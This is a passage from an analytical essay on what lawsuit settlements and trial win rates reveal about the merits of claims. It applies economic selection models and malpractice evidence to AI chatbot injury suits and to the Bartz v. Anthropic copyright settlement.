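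The Asymmetric Stakes Hypothesis matters more for AI companies, since a company may lose far more from a verdict than the plaintiff would gain. In the third row of the speeding table, the injured man puts his chance of winning at 50 percent and the driver puts it at 16 percent. With $10 million at stake, he will accept no less than $4 million and she will pay no more than $2.6 million, so they go to trial. If losing would cost her $20 million, because a verdict would also drive away customers or lead to more lawsuits, she will pay up to $4.2 million and they can settle. A defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain takes to trial only the claims it feels surest of defeating. Plaintiffs then lose most trials, and the settled claims include many that they would have won.

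### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both parties are equally well informed. In many disputes, though, one side knows much more than the other, and economists began modeling that difference in the early 1980s. According to Daughety's *Settlement* (1997), Ivan P'ng published the first such model in which the parties also bargain strategically. Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984) introduced the one that became standard. In screening models like these, the uninformed side makes a single offer, and the informed side accepts it or goes to trial.

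Suppose that a family sues a chatbot company for 100, and that a trial would cost each side 10. The company knows from its own files whether the chance that a court will hold it liable is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The family knows only that the three types of company are equally common. A company with a 0.8 chance of losing expects a trial to cost it 80 plus 10, so it will accept any demand up to 90. The 0.5 company will accept up to 60 and the 0.2 company up to 30. The family has four sensible choices:

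| Family's demand | Companies that accept | Family's average return | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90 | None | 40 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.8 | 46.7 | 35% |
| 60 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 43.3 | 20% |
| 30 | All three | 30 | No trials |

The family does best by demanding 90. A company with an 80 percent chance of losing at trial pays that. The family goes to trial against the others, netting an average of 40 from a company with a 50 percent chance of losing and 10 from one with a 20 percent chance. The three types are equally likely, so the family expects 46.7 overall. Cutting the demand to 60 would gain the family 20 in avoided trial costs whenever the company had a 50 percent chance of losing, but would give up 30 whenever the chance was 80 percent. The family therefore demands 90, and only the companies with the worst files settle. Plaintiffs win 35 percent of the trials,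 although the average claim has a 50 percent chance. An outsider who took the trials as representative would estimate a settled claim's chance of winning at 35 percent, when it was actually 80 percent.

Trial costs can change plaintiffs' win rate even when the claims stay the same. If a trial cost each side 16 instead of 10, settling with a company that has a 0.5 chance of losing would save 32, more than the 30 the family would give up by asking less of a company with a 0.8 chance. The family would therefore cut its demand to 66, only companies with a 0.2 chance of losing would go to trial, and plaintiffs would win 20 percent of the time.

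If the information is reversed, the family knows whether its claim has a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 chance of winning, and the company, which does not, makes one offer. Trial is worth 10, 40 and 70 to the three types of family, so each accepts any offer of at least that much. Offering 10 costs the company the least, 53.3 on average including trials, compared with 56.7 for an offer of 40 and 70 for an offer every family would accept. Only the weakest claims settle, and plaintiffs win 65 percent of the trials. A settlement now shows that the claim had a 20 percent chance. The settlement price is 90 in the first scenario and 10 in this one, but an outsider who knows only that the case settled cannot tell which scenario applies without knowing who held the information.

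Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used this logic to predict that plaintiffs should win less than half of trials in fields where defendants know more, and more than half where plaintiffs do. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that the screening model does not tie the win rate to one half. Suppose that half the companies have a 0.7 chance of losing and half a 0.95 chance, with the same stake and costs as before. The family does best to demand 105, which only the 0.95 companies accept, so plaintiffs win 70 percent of the trials although the companies know more. Shavell also proved that, whatever the win rate at trial, the settled claims could have had any win rate if they had been tried. In the screening model, when defendants know more, plaintiffs still win less often at trial than they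 would if every claim were tried, and the settled claims are stronger than the ones at trial.

Signalling models let the informed side make the offer. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde built the standard one in 1986. If the company knows the odds, it would like to offer little and pretend that the claim is weak, so the family has to turn down low offers more often than high ones. When it does so often enough, a company facing a strong claim gains nothing by pretending, and each offer reveals the true odds. Klerman and Lee later adapted the model to claims that differ in their chance of success, and Gelbach gives the resulting formula for the share of claims that go to trial:

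share tried = 1 − e^(−(1 − q)/K)

Here q is the chance of liability, from 0 to 1, and K is the two sides' trial costs as a share of the stake. In the example K is 0.2, so 98 percent of claims with a 0.2 chance of liability go to trial, as do 92 percent of those with a 0.5 chance and 63 percent of those with a 0.8 chance. These trial rates are far higher than any real court's, but as in the screening model, the informed company is more likely to settle stronger claims.

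Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models*, point out that in the signalling model the family can work out the company's exact chance of losing from the offer, though outsiders cannot if the amount is confidential. In the screening model, the family learns from a settlement only that this chance was high enough to make the company accept, and the exact figure comes out only if the bargaining fails.

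A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is unrealistic, since people who receive offers usually make counteroffers. Daughety and Reinganum defend it as a model of the last exchange before a trial date. They also describe a version by Kathryn Spier in which the uninformed plaintiff makes a series of demands. A new group of defendants accepts in each round, which fits the common pattern of some cases settling quickly and others just before trial. If the demands fall over time, the companies that expect to lose the most at trial accept first, so an early settlement is a worse sign for the company than a late one.

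*Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Joel Waldfogel, 1998) compares what two families of models predict about plaintiffs' win rate at trial as the share of cases tried falls. If trials come from chance differences of opinion, as Priest and Klein assumed, the rate should move towards 50 percent. If they come from one side's private knowledge, it should move towards 0 or 100 percent, because informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win.

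### Who knows more in an AI case

When a family sues over a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot, the company has the chat logs, its internal test results and any messages its staff wrote about the risk. The family knows the user's history, including earlier illness, trouble at school and other problems that year. The company therefore knows more about whether it was careless, while the family may well know more about whether the chatbot caused the death. On the law, both sides can read the same rulings about whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech, so they can disagree only about what the next judge will do. Priest and Klein's model, in which two equally informed sides guess at the outcome, fits that disagreement better.

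Klerman and colleagues argue that divided knowledge of this kind is normal. In their example, a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with other people's, but each knows something about the other's subject. When they modeled this overlapping knowledge with explicit settlement offers, close cases still tended to go to trial, but the win rate depended on who made the offer. A plaintiff who makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand settles nearly all the cases she would probably lose, along with those she is almost certain to win. She tries the cases she is likely but not very likely to win, so she wins more than half. A defendant who makes the offer also wins more than half. A strong trial record may therefore show only that one side had a somewhat stronger position in a series of fairly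 close cases.

Daughety and Reinganum's 1994 model is the closest match to the chatbot suits. In it, only the plaintiff knows how badly she was hurt, and only the defendant knows how likely a court is to hold it liable. Klerman and colleagues report that in this model, whichever side makes the offer, cases settle more often when the defendant is more likely to be liable. If the chatbot cases work the same way, a settlement should raise an outsider's estimate that the company was at fault. It would be weaker evidence about the cause of the death, because the family may know more about that than the company does, and a family that doubted its own account would be more willing to accept a modest offer.

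The company's information advantage depends on when the case settles. The standard models assume that the informed side cannot prove what it knows, or can do so only at a cost. Chat logs don't fit that assumption well, because a company whose logs clear it can show them to the family's lawyers in the first month and has good reason to. Internal test results are harder to use as proof, because the company can pick the flattering ones and the family needs an expert to read them. Once a judge lets the case proceed, the family gets much of this material anyway in the exchange of evidence before trial. The screening model therefore best fits settlements reached before that exchange, when the company knows its files and the family is guessing. After both sides have read the same documents, any remaining disagreement is mostly about what a jury would make of them.

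The information imbalance is simpler in copyright suits. The developer knows which books it copied and where it got them, while the authors at first know little beyond what the model can reproduce. The authors know a good deal about their own sales, but sales bear more on damages than on whether the developer infringed.

### Whether win rates can say anything about settled claims

The plaintiffs' win rate at trial, taken by itself, supports almost no conclusion about the claims that settled. Suppose that juries decide the first twenty chatbot injury suits to reach trial and plaintiffs win seven. That 35 percent win rate is the same as in the example where every settled claim had an 80 percent chance of winning. Plaintiffs would also lose most trials if the companies had more at stake than the people suing them.

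Priest and Klein went further and expected the win rate at trial to stay much the same when the law or the claims changed. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, disagreed, arguing that selection is only partial and so reduces changes in the win rate without eliminating them. In the invented accidents, suppose the speed limit drops from 30 to 25 miles per hour, everybody drives as before, and the same 900 claims come in. The share of claims that would win rises from 75 percent to 89 percent. If the claims within 10 miles per hour of the limit go to trial, the win rate at trial rises less, from 67 percent to 75 percent. If only those within 1 mile per hour do, it rises by less than a point. Priest and Klein's conclusion holds only if trials are limited to such close cases. Klerman and Lee think the wider range is much closer to reality, because about a third of American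 cases end in some way other than settlement.

Gelbach objects that this depends on an assumption nobody can check. Klerman and Lee's proof for Priest and Klein's model requires the distribution of disputes to be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its curve never bends upwards. The normal distribution is log-concave, but Student's t distribution, which has slightly fatter tails, is not, even in a version that looks almost identical on a graph. The quality of a dispute is an abstraction that no one measures, so nobody can tell which of the two curves describes it.

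His second objection concerns screening, which the chatbot example can illustrate with twelve claims, four of each strength, with the same stake and costs of 10 each. The family demands 90, and plaintiffs win 35 percent of trials. A new ruling then helps plaintiffs and strengthens three of the four weak claims.

| Claims with chance 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | Average chance | Best demand | Win rate at trial |
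|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 / 4 (before the ruling) | 50% | 90 | 35% |
| 1 / 4 / 7 (three weak claims become strong) | 65% | 90 | 44% |
| 1 / 7 / 4 (three weak claims become middling) | 57.5% | 60 | 20% |

In the second row, the win rate rises with the strength of the claims, as Klerman and Lee predict. In the third row, the claims also get stronger, but middling claims are now so common that the family does better by lowering its demand and settling them. Only the last weak claim goes to trial, and the win rate falls from 35 percent to 20 percent. Klerman and Lee's proof for this model excludes the third row by assuming that the ruling increases the number of strong claims proportionally more than the number of middling ones. Gelbach objects that this comes very close to assuming that selection does not matter. Klerman and Lee had acknowledged the point by stating their result for a "sufficiently"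 more favourable legal standard.

The one direct test Klerman and Lee know of gives them some support. It found that plaintiffs in job-discrimination suits won less often in recessions, when weaker claims probably came in. For AI cases, though, Gelbach's third row is not far-fetched. Judge Conway's order in the Garcia suit did not make any family's case a sure winner, but if other courts follow her, claims that would have failed at the outset will become arguable, which is the shift from weak to middling. Companies might then settle more of these claims and win a larger share of the few that still go to trial, even while the law was moving in plaintiffs' favor.

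## Measured evidence on the strength of settled claims

The economic models differ on whether settled claims are stronger or weaker than tried ones, and win rates at trial cannot show which models are right. Examining settled claims directly is hard because most settlements are confidential and courts rarely judge a case that the parties have already ended. A few researchers have managed it: some read insurers' files, others obtained confidential forms that New York lawyers file with a court, and one found a period in English history when juries gave verdicts even in settled cases.

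### Doctors' ratings of malpractice files

The best evidence comes from American medical malpractice claims. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) drew a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five liability insurers. Doctors in the relevant specialties spent an average of 1.6 hours reviewing each claim's insurance file and medical records, then rated their confidence that a medical error had caused the injury from 1 (little or no evidence of error) to 6 (virtually certain). The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an error, which gave 889 claims with an error and 515 with an injury but no error.

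The ratios in this table, and the shares in the last column, follow from the study's counts:

| How the claim ended | Error claims (889) | Non-error claims (515) | Likelihood ratio | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer paid out of court | 614 (69%) | 134 (26%) | 2.7 | 82% |
| Closed out of court, no payment | 184 (21%) | 264 (51%) | 0.4 | 41% |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 39 (4%) | 11 (2%) | 2.1 | 78% |
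| Defendant won at trial | 52 (6%) | 106 (21%) | 0.3 | 33% |

Insurers were 2.7 times as likely to pay an error claim out of court as a non-error claim. Overall, 63 percent of claims involved an error, compared with 82 percent of those paid out of court. When the 50 claims with jury awards are included, insurers paid 73 percent of error claims and 28 percent of non-error claims, a ratio of 2.6.

Knowing only that a claim never reached a verdict reveals much less about its merits. Ten percent of the error claims went to trial, against 23 percent of the non-error claims, so 90 percent of error claims and 77 percent of the others avoided trial, a ratio of only 1.2. Learning that a claim avoided trial would raise the estimated chance that it involved error from 63 percent to 67. The claims that avoided trial consisted of 748 that brought the patient money, most of them sound, and 448 that brought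 nothing, most of them unsound. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) reports the same two trial rates, but it uses the same sample, so it is not a second finding.

For anyone following a lawsuit through the court's public filings, the ratio that applies to a dismissed case is 1.2 unless there is some sign that the defendant paid.

A payment out of court was about as good a sign of error as a plaintiff's victory at trial, though only 50 plaintiffs won at trial. Among tried claims, a win was strong evidence of error, because plaintiffs won 43 percent of the error claims and 9 percent of the non-error claims. But non-error claims were more than twice as likely to reach trial, which offsets more than half of that difference. Because valid claims often lose at trial, the ratios in the table indicate how likely it is that an error occurred, not the patient's chance of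 winning.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which claims are compared. The insurers paid more often at each step up the reviewers' scale:

| Reviewers' score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims paid | 19% | 32% | 52% | 61% | 72% | 84% |

A claim with a score of 6 was 4.4 times as likely to be paid as one with a score of 1. But a claim just above the line between error and no error was only 1.2 times as likely to be paid as one just below it. An outsider could therefore use payment to tell clear errors from clear non-errors fairly well, but could learn almost nothing from it about close calls. Studdert and Mello likewise found that insurers were more likely to pay a claim without merit, or refuse one with merit, when the reviewers thought it was a close call.

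### How far to trust the 2.7

The reviewers could see the outcome of each claim. The researchers told them to ignore it, but a doctor who knows that an insurer paid $400,000 may be more likely to find an error. Suppose this knowledge changed the judgment from no error to error in 50 of the 748 claims that insurers paid out of court. Moving those 50 to the non-error group would cut the ratio from 2.7 to 2.1.

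Random mistakes by the reviewers would have the opposite effect, because they make the two groups look more alike than they are. The true ratio could therefore be higher than 2.7. A second doctor reread about a tenth of the files, and the two doctors agreed on whether there had been an error with a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses.

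The sample also contained many severe injuries and many academic hospitals, and insurers paid an unusually large share of the claims. Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, found that 65.9 percent of 6,779 closed claims were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed and only 22.8 percent settled. Studdert and colleagues review earlier studies in which defendants paid 16 to 59 percent of the claims rated as without merit. If those defendants had paid 73 percent of the sound claims, the likelihood ratio would range from 1.2 to 4.6.

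Peters (2007), in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, reviewed more than a dozen such studies and found a more consistent pattern. Patients received a settlement payment in 10 to 20 percent of weak claims, 40 to 65 percent of toss-ups and 85 to 90 percent of strong ones. On these figures, a strong claim was four to nine times as likely to bring a payment as a weak one, but at most about twice as likely as a toss-up.

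The exception was a well-known Harvard study of New York hospitals, published in 1996, which concluded that the merits had no bearing on whether a claim settled. Peters gives several reasons to discount it. It covered few settled cases and sorted claims into only two groups, negligent and not negligent. Claims on which its two reviewers disagreed went into the second group, so some of its "meritless" claims were close cases, which defendants often settle.

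Peters also defends many of the payments on weak claims. Professionals who rate the same piece of work disagree about a quarter of the time, and a payment may be no more than a hospital forgiving an unpaid bill. Such token payments make settlements harder to learn from, because a study that records only whether the patient received anything counts them the same as a million-dollar payment. Studdert and colleagues found that payments averaged $313,205 on non-error claims and $521,560 on error claims, so the size of a payment carries some information about a claim's merit that the fact of payment does not.

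### Estimating the chance of winning from the price

Reviewers can judge whether a doctor made an error, but not how a jury would have decided the case. Danzon and Lillard (1983), in *Settlement Out of Court*, tried to estimate the patient's chance of winning at trial in 5,832 malpractice claims that insurers closed in 1974 and 1976. Patients dropped 43 percent of the claims, settled 51 percent and took 7 percent to a verdict, winning 28 percent of those.

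Danzon and Lillard had little information about the quality of care, so they inferred the strength of claims from settlement amounts. They estimated that the average settled claim brought 74 percent of what a jury would have awarded if the patient had won. If the patient had only a 22 percent chance of winning, as the tried cases alone would suggest, a defendant that cared only about money would pay at most about a third of the potential award, even if a trial cost it 30 percent of that award. Defendants paid far more, so they must have expected to lose more often. Danzon and Lillard put the chance of winning at 57 to 77 percent for settled claims and 39 to 53 percent for dropped ones, depending on the assumptions about legal costs and bargaining power.

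These figures agree with the file reviews, but they are weaker evidence because the calculation assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and right on average about their chances, and that the settlement price depends only on those chances, the likely award and the costs of trial. Danzon and Lillard's results show that other things affected the price. The most a defendant would offer was 42 percent higher when at least one defendant was an individual physician than when all were institutions. They had predicted this because a trial takes more of a doctor's time and embarrasses him more. Some of what looks like a high chance of winning may therefore reflect doctors' willingness to pay more to avoid trial.

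Danzon and Lillard also found that settlements were much closer to the defendant's maximum than to the plaintiff's minimum. Schwartz and Wickelgren's bargaining theory predicts the reverse, and Peters believes malpractice defendants have the stronger bargaining position. Danzon and Lillard warn that their estimate may be sensitive to their assumptions, and it affects the calculated chance of winning for settled claims. That chance would be 77 percent if the two sides had split the difference, and 57 to 70 percent if the plaintiff had always got the defendant's maximum.

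### Juries that judged settled cases

In thirteenth-century England, the victims of crime or their relatives prosecuted most cases and could settle with the accused. For part of that century, royal judges ignored these settlements and sent the accused to a jury anyway. Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* uses these cases from 1239 to the early 1260s, when many defendants probably did not yet know that a settlement would not protect them. Jurors could reach a verdict without the prosecutor's help because they were local men who were supposed to know the facts already.

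One defendant, Ivo Quarel, had been fishing without permission when a man named John challenged him. Quarel struck John on the head with a hatchet, took him by boat to another county and framed him for theft. He and John settled before the trial. The jurors told the judges about the settlement and then described the attack. Quarel had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

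Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 82 percent of the settled cases but in only 37 percent of the cases that the prosecutor took to trial. Klerman and Lee reverse these two figures in their survey of the field, but Klerman's original paper is clear that the defendants who settled were more often found guilty. When the prosecutor had dropped the case without a settlement, juries declared the accused innocent 74 percent of the time. The malpractice files show a similar pattern, with errors in 82 percent of the claims that insurers paid out of court and 44 percent of those that went to trial.

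Many of the medieval records do not show whether the parties settled or what the jury decided. Klerman concedes that the missing cases could erase the difference if they were extremely unlike the recorded ones, but he thinks this is implausible. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. If so, some of the 82 percent reflects that inference rather than what they knew about the crime. Juries also sometimes found people guilty of a lesser offense than the one charged, and neither figure counts those verdicts.

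Klerman explains the gap by what each side stood to lose. A convicted defendant paid a fine to the king or, occasionally, was hanged, while the prosecutor gained no money from a conviction. Guilty defendants therefore had reason to pay the prosecutor to settle, as the Priest-Klein model predicts when the defendant has more at stake. The same gap would appear if defendants knew better than their accusers whether they were guilty. AI companies usually have more to lose than the plaintiff and know more about their own conduct, so on either explanation the claims they settle should be stronger than the claims that go to trial.

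### When settlements and judgments are worth the same

The main evidence on the other side comes from New York. Since 1957, lawyers there who work for a share of the winnings have had to file a confidential form stating how each case ended and how much the client received. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, obtained a court order to use the forms from Manhattan and the Bronx for 2004 to 2013, which cover 292,689 cases. The average settlement was $89,168. The average result in cases that a court decided was $92,534, including the 71 percent in which the plaintiff got nothing.

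If defendants knew more than plaintiffs and settled mainly the strong claims, as the screening model predicts, the settlements should have been worth more on average. One interpretation in Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, is that selection effects are small or nonexistent. Their simple model without selection fits the figures, but their draft shows that more general versions of the screening, signalling and Priest-Klein models do too. The averages could also match if plaintiffs knew more in some cases and defendants in others, so that the two effects canceled out.

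New York could also be reconciled with the malpractice studies more simply if settled claims had a better chance of success than tried ones but a smaller potential award. In the New York cases that courts decided, plaintiffs won 29 percent of the time and received $315,187 on average when they did, which gives the average of $92,534 across all decided cases. If the settled claims had a 60 percent chance of winning but would have brought only $150,000, their average value would be $90,000, almost the same, although they were twice as likely to succeed.

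Other data suggest that tried cases do have more at stake. Danzon and Lillard estimated that the claims patients won at trial had about twice the potential award of the claims that settled. Klerman and Lee also cite Leandra Lederman's study of tax disputes, in which cases with more at stake were more likely to go to trial. The New York forms do not record the potential award in settled cases, so nobody can check whether case size explains the match there. The forms are good evidence that settling did not cost plaintiffs money on average, but weak evidence about whether the settled claims were sound.

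### How many claims settle

In H. Laurence Ross's classic study of car-insurance claims, 64 percent of claims settled, 32 percent ended with no trial and no payment, and 4 percent went to trial. Helland and colleagues think a misreading of this study may be one source of the common claim that 95 percent of cases settle, or even 99 percent.

Lawsuits can also end without a trial or a settlement. In a study of two federal districts, Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers found settlement rates of 57.7 and 71.6 percent. Judges ended about 13 percent of cases by ruling on motions. Helland and colleagues argue that these settlement rates are too high. The dockets marked only about 22 percent of cases as settled, and Eisenberg and Lanvers had to infer the rest from voluntary dismissals, some of which surely came from plaintiffs giving up. *The Visible Trial*, a law review article on all federal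 cases filed from 1980 to 2019, reports that fewer than 2 percent of civil filings reached trial but that courts actively helped resolve a majority of claims. Klerman and Lee's figure of around two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate for American lawsuits in general. New York's injury cases are unusual, with 91 percent of filed suits ending in a settlement and only 2.4 percent in a court's decision.

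The settlement rate limits how much anyone can learn from the bare fact that a case settled. Let p be the share of claims that are sound and s the larger share that settle. The likelihood ratio is highest if every sound claim settles. Unsound claims then make up the remaining s − p of all settlements, which means that they settle at a rate of (s − p)/(1 − p). So:

highest possible likelihood ratio = (1 − p) / (s − p)

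If half of all claims are sound and two-thirds of all claims settle, sound claims can settle at up to 3 times the rate of unsound ones. That limit falls to about 1.2 if 91 percent settle, as in New York's filed suits, and to about 1.02 if 99 percent do. Where nearly every claim settles, the fact of settlement is therefore weak evidence of merit, and an outsider has to look at the amount.

In a 1995 study, Joel Waldfogel compared trial rates with plaintiffs' win rates. According to Klerman and Lee, he found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about 10 percent of cases went to trial, and that win rates varied widely where trials were common. They take this as support for the Priest-Klein model, under which one can infer little about a claim's merits from the fact that it settled.

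The studies with direct access to the claims don't fit that pattern well. In the files that Studdert and colleagues examined, 15 percent of claims went to trial, and plaintiffs won 21 percent of those trials. Courts decided barely 1 percent of the New York cases, and plaintiffs won 29 percent of those. Win rates this low would result if defendants knew more than plaintiffs or had more to lose. But Helland and colleagues, citing Gelbach, note that a generalized Priest-Klein model can accommodate almost any combination of win rates and settlement rates. The files and the medieval verdicts therefore deserve more weight than win rates, because in both someone assessed the settled claims.

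### What carries over to AI claims

No one has published a comparable expert review of AI injury claims, and a good one would be difficult. The reviewers would need the chat logs, the company's safety tests and the user's medical history. They would also need an accepted standard for how a chatbot should respond to, say, a teenager who mentions suicide, and no profession has had decades to develop one. The malpractice reviewers agreed least about missed or delayed diagnoses, where they had to judge whether someone should have noticed a problem sooner. Many chatbot claims depend on a similar judgment, and then on the harder causal question of whether a better answer would have changed what the user did.

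AI liability law is unsettled, which further weakens the link between payment and the truth of a claim. Malpractice law is old, and Studdert and colleagues say that medical error and legal negligence are so close that even experts have trouble explaining the difference. An insurer deciding whether to pay therefore mostly had to judge whether the doctor had made a mistake. A chatbot company also has to guess how judges will rule on open legal questions, so it may refuse to pay a family whose account is true, or pay one whose account is doubtful.

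AI companies also have different reasons to pay than malpractice insurers did. Insurers could estimate a claim's value from decades of verdicts, but chatbot companies have no comparable record. Peters notes that settlements of weak malpractice claims reportedly became rarer after a federal law required defendants to report every payment to a national database. No such database exists for AI settlements, so a company can pay a weak claim without adding to a public record of payments. AI companies may also fear a public trial more than malpractice insurers did. If they pay more weak claims for these reasons, the likelihood ratio falls. For example, using invented figures, the ratio would be 1.6 if they paid 80 percent of sound claims and 50 percent of unsound ones.

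For a chatbot injury suit that ends in a known payment, 2.7 therefore probably overstates how much evidence the payment provides about the facts, and something between 1.2 and 2 seems more reasonable. That range is a judgment, since nobody has measured it. The direction of the effect is better supported, because settled claims were sound more often than tried ones in both the malpractice reviews and the medieval verdicts.

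Copyright suits are closer to malpractice cases in which liability is often apparent from the record without much expert analysis. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* discusses one such type of case, in which surgeons left an object inside a patient. These cases are probably overrepresented among paid claims because liability is often so apparent. A developer's download logs can likewise show which books it copied, and a payment in a case with such logs is good evidence that the copying happened. It is much weaker evidence that the copying was illegal, because the logs don't establish whether training a model on a book is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying.

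## Reading the amount: Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors

In most settled AI cases, outsiders know neither the settlement amount nor what a judge thought of the claim. In Bartz v. Anthropic, in which authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude for copying their books from pirate websites, outsiders know both, as well as how many books the money covers. Even so, the amount is consistent with almost any estimate of the authors' chance of winning.

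### From the ruling to the first payments

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company acquired its books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded about 197,000 pirated books. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen and, in July 2022, another two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It kept them all in a "central library", including books it had decided never to use for training. From 2024 it also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

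Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately in June 2025. He held that training language models on the books was fair use, because its purpose was so different from that of the books and because the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. Keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought the books and each pirated copy took the place of a sale.

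On piracy, the judge denied Anthropic's request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, but that was not a win for the authors. He had to read the disputed evidence in their favor, and he left the pirated copies and the damages for a jury.

On 17 July 2025 the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of almost everyone who owned the rights to a book from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, provided the book had a standard catalog number and the owner had registered the copyright in time. These limits and the removal of duplicates reduced about seven million copies to 482,460 books.

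Alsup had set the trial for 1 December. Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the certification, and it asked Alsup for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling, a request he was due to hear on 28 August. He was also due to decide in August which of the company's communications with its lawyers the authors could see. The two sides signed an outline settlement on 25 August.

Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion plus interest and destroy the pirated files, and it gets nothing back if few owners come forward. By mid-April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 percent. The judge also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to $101.6 million.

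Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, repeats an estimate of about $3,127 per claimed book after costs in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). It also reports that in August two groups of lawyers appealed over fees, and a class member who objected to the payouts and the exclusion of unregistered books also appealed. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026 and would cover about 70 percent of each award, with the rest to follow Anthropic's last installment.

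### What $3,100 a book implies

The $1.5 billion settlement works out to $3,109 for each of 482,460 books. Estimating Anthropic's chance of losing from that figure requires a guess at what a jury would have awarded. Instead of proving their losses, owners of registered works can choose statutory damages, which the jury sets for each work within a range in the Copyright Act. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copying was willful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the copier reasonably believed that its use was fair.

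If both sides cared only about the average verdict and ignored legal costs, the chance of losing would be the settlement divided by the total award:

| Jury's award per book | Total for 482,460 books | Implied chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.10 billion | 1,554% |
| $750 | $0.36 billion | 415% |
| $3,109 | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| $10,000 | $4.8 billion | 31% |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% |
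| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% |

The first two rows give a chance above 100 percent, which is impossible. If Anthropic had been sure that a jury would award $750 a book, losing the trial would have cost it about a quarter of what it paid. It must have feared a larger award, or some other loss from going to trial. The court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) mentions a study that found $750 to be the most common award in cases that copyright owners win. Anthropic therefore paid more than four times the most common award.

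A mixture of possible awards could also produce the price. Suppose the company put its chance of being found liable at 90 percent and expected that a jury would then award $750 a book 49 times out of 50 and about $136,000 the other time. Its average loss would be $3,109 a book. A company that thought it would probably win, with a 31 percent chance of losing and an award of $10,000 a book if it did, would have about the same average loss.

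Legal costs explain little of the amount, so this was not a nuisance payment. The judge valued the class lawyers' time, including work they expected to do until February 2027, at $27 million. Even if finishing the case had cost Anthropic four times as much, that would be about 7 percent of the settlement. The company may still have paid extra to avoid publicity, delay or trouble with investors, but there are no public figures for what avoiding them was worth.

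The same arithmetic shows why a demand is even less informative than a settlement. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs and other works. Twenty thousand works at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work come to exactly $3 billion. At the price per book in the authors' settlement, the total would be $62 million.

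### The piracy claim and the training claim

The settlement is some evidence that Anthropic would have lost on piracy, but the June ruling was already better evidence. Someone who had read the ruling might have put the chance of liability at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. Even if sound claims were twice as likely to settle as unsound ones, the settlement would raise that only to about 95 percent. The amount is better evidence of the damages Anthropic feared than of whether it had broken the law.

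Whether the June ruling on piracy was correct remains open. Alsup wrote in the certification order that his earlier decision made clear that Anthropic was liable for all the pirated copies. Three months later, in the preliminary approval opinion, he wrote that the authors had "a strong case on the downloading" but might lose, since they would have to prove the facts to a jury and either side could appeal. He gave the risks more space in the second opinion because he was deciding whether the class was wise to give up a trial, rather than whether one trial could decide everyone's claims.

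The settlement is not evidence that training a model on copyrighted books is illegal, since Anthropic had won on that question two months earlier. The class definition depends on which books the company downloaded, and the settlement pays the same amount for each book whether or not a model ever trained on it. Anthropic also stated in the settlement that neither library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

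News coverage often blurs this. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says that Anthropic used the pirated copies to train Claude. Alsup did find in 2025 that Anthropic had trained models on parts of the pirated collections. His finding and Anthropic's statement can both be true if those models were never released, but no trial tested the statement.

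The class also gave up its training claims. The settlement releases all claims about past copying at every stage before a model produces output, so the authors lost their chance to appeal the fair-use ruling. Part of the $1.5 billion might have paid for that, but probably only a small part. The Copyright Act allows one statutory award per work, however many times a defendant copied it, so for these books, winning the appeal would have given the authors a second basis for the same award.

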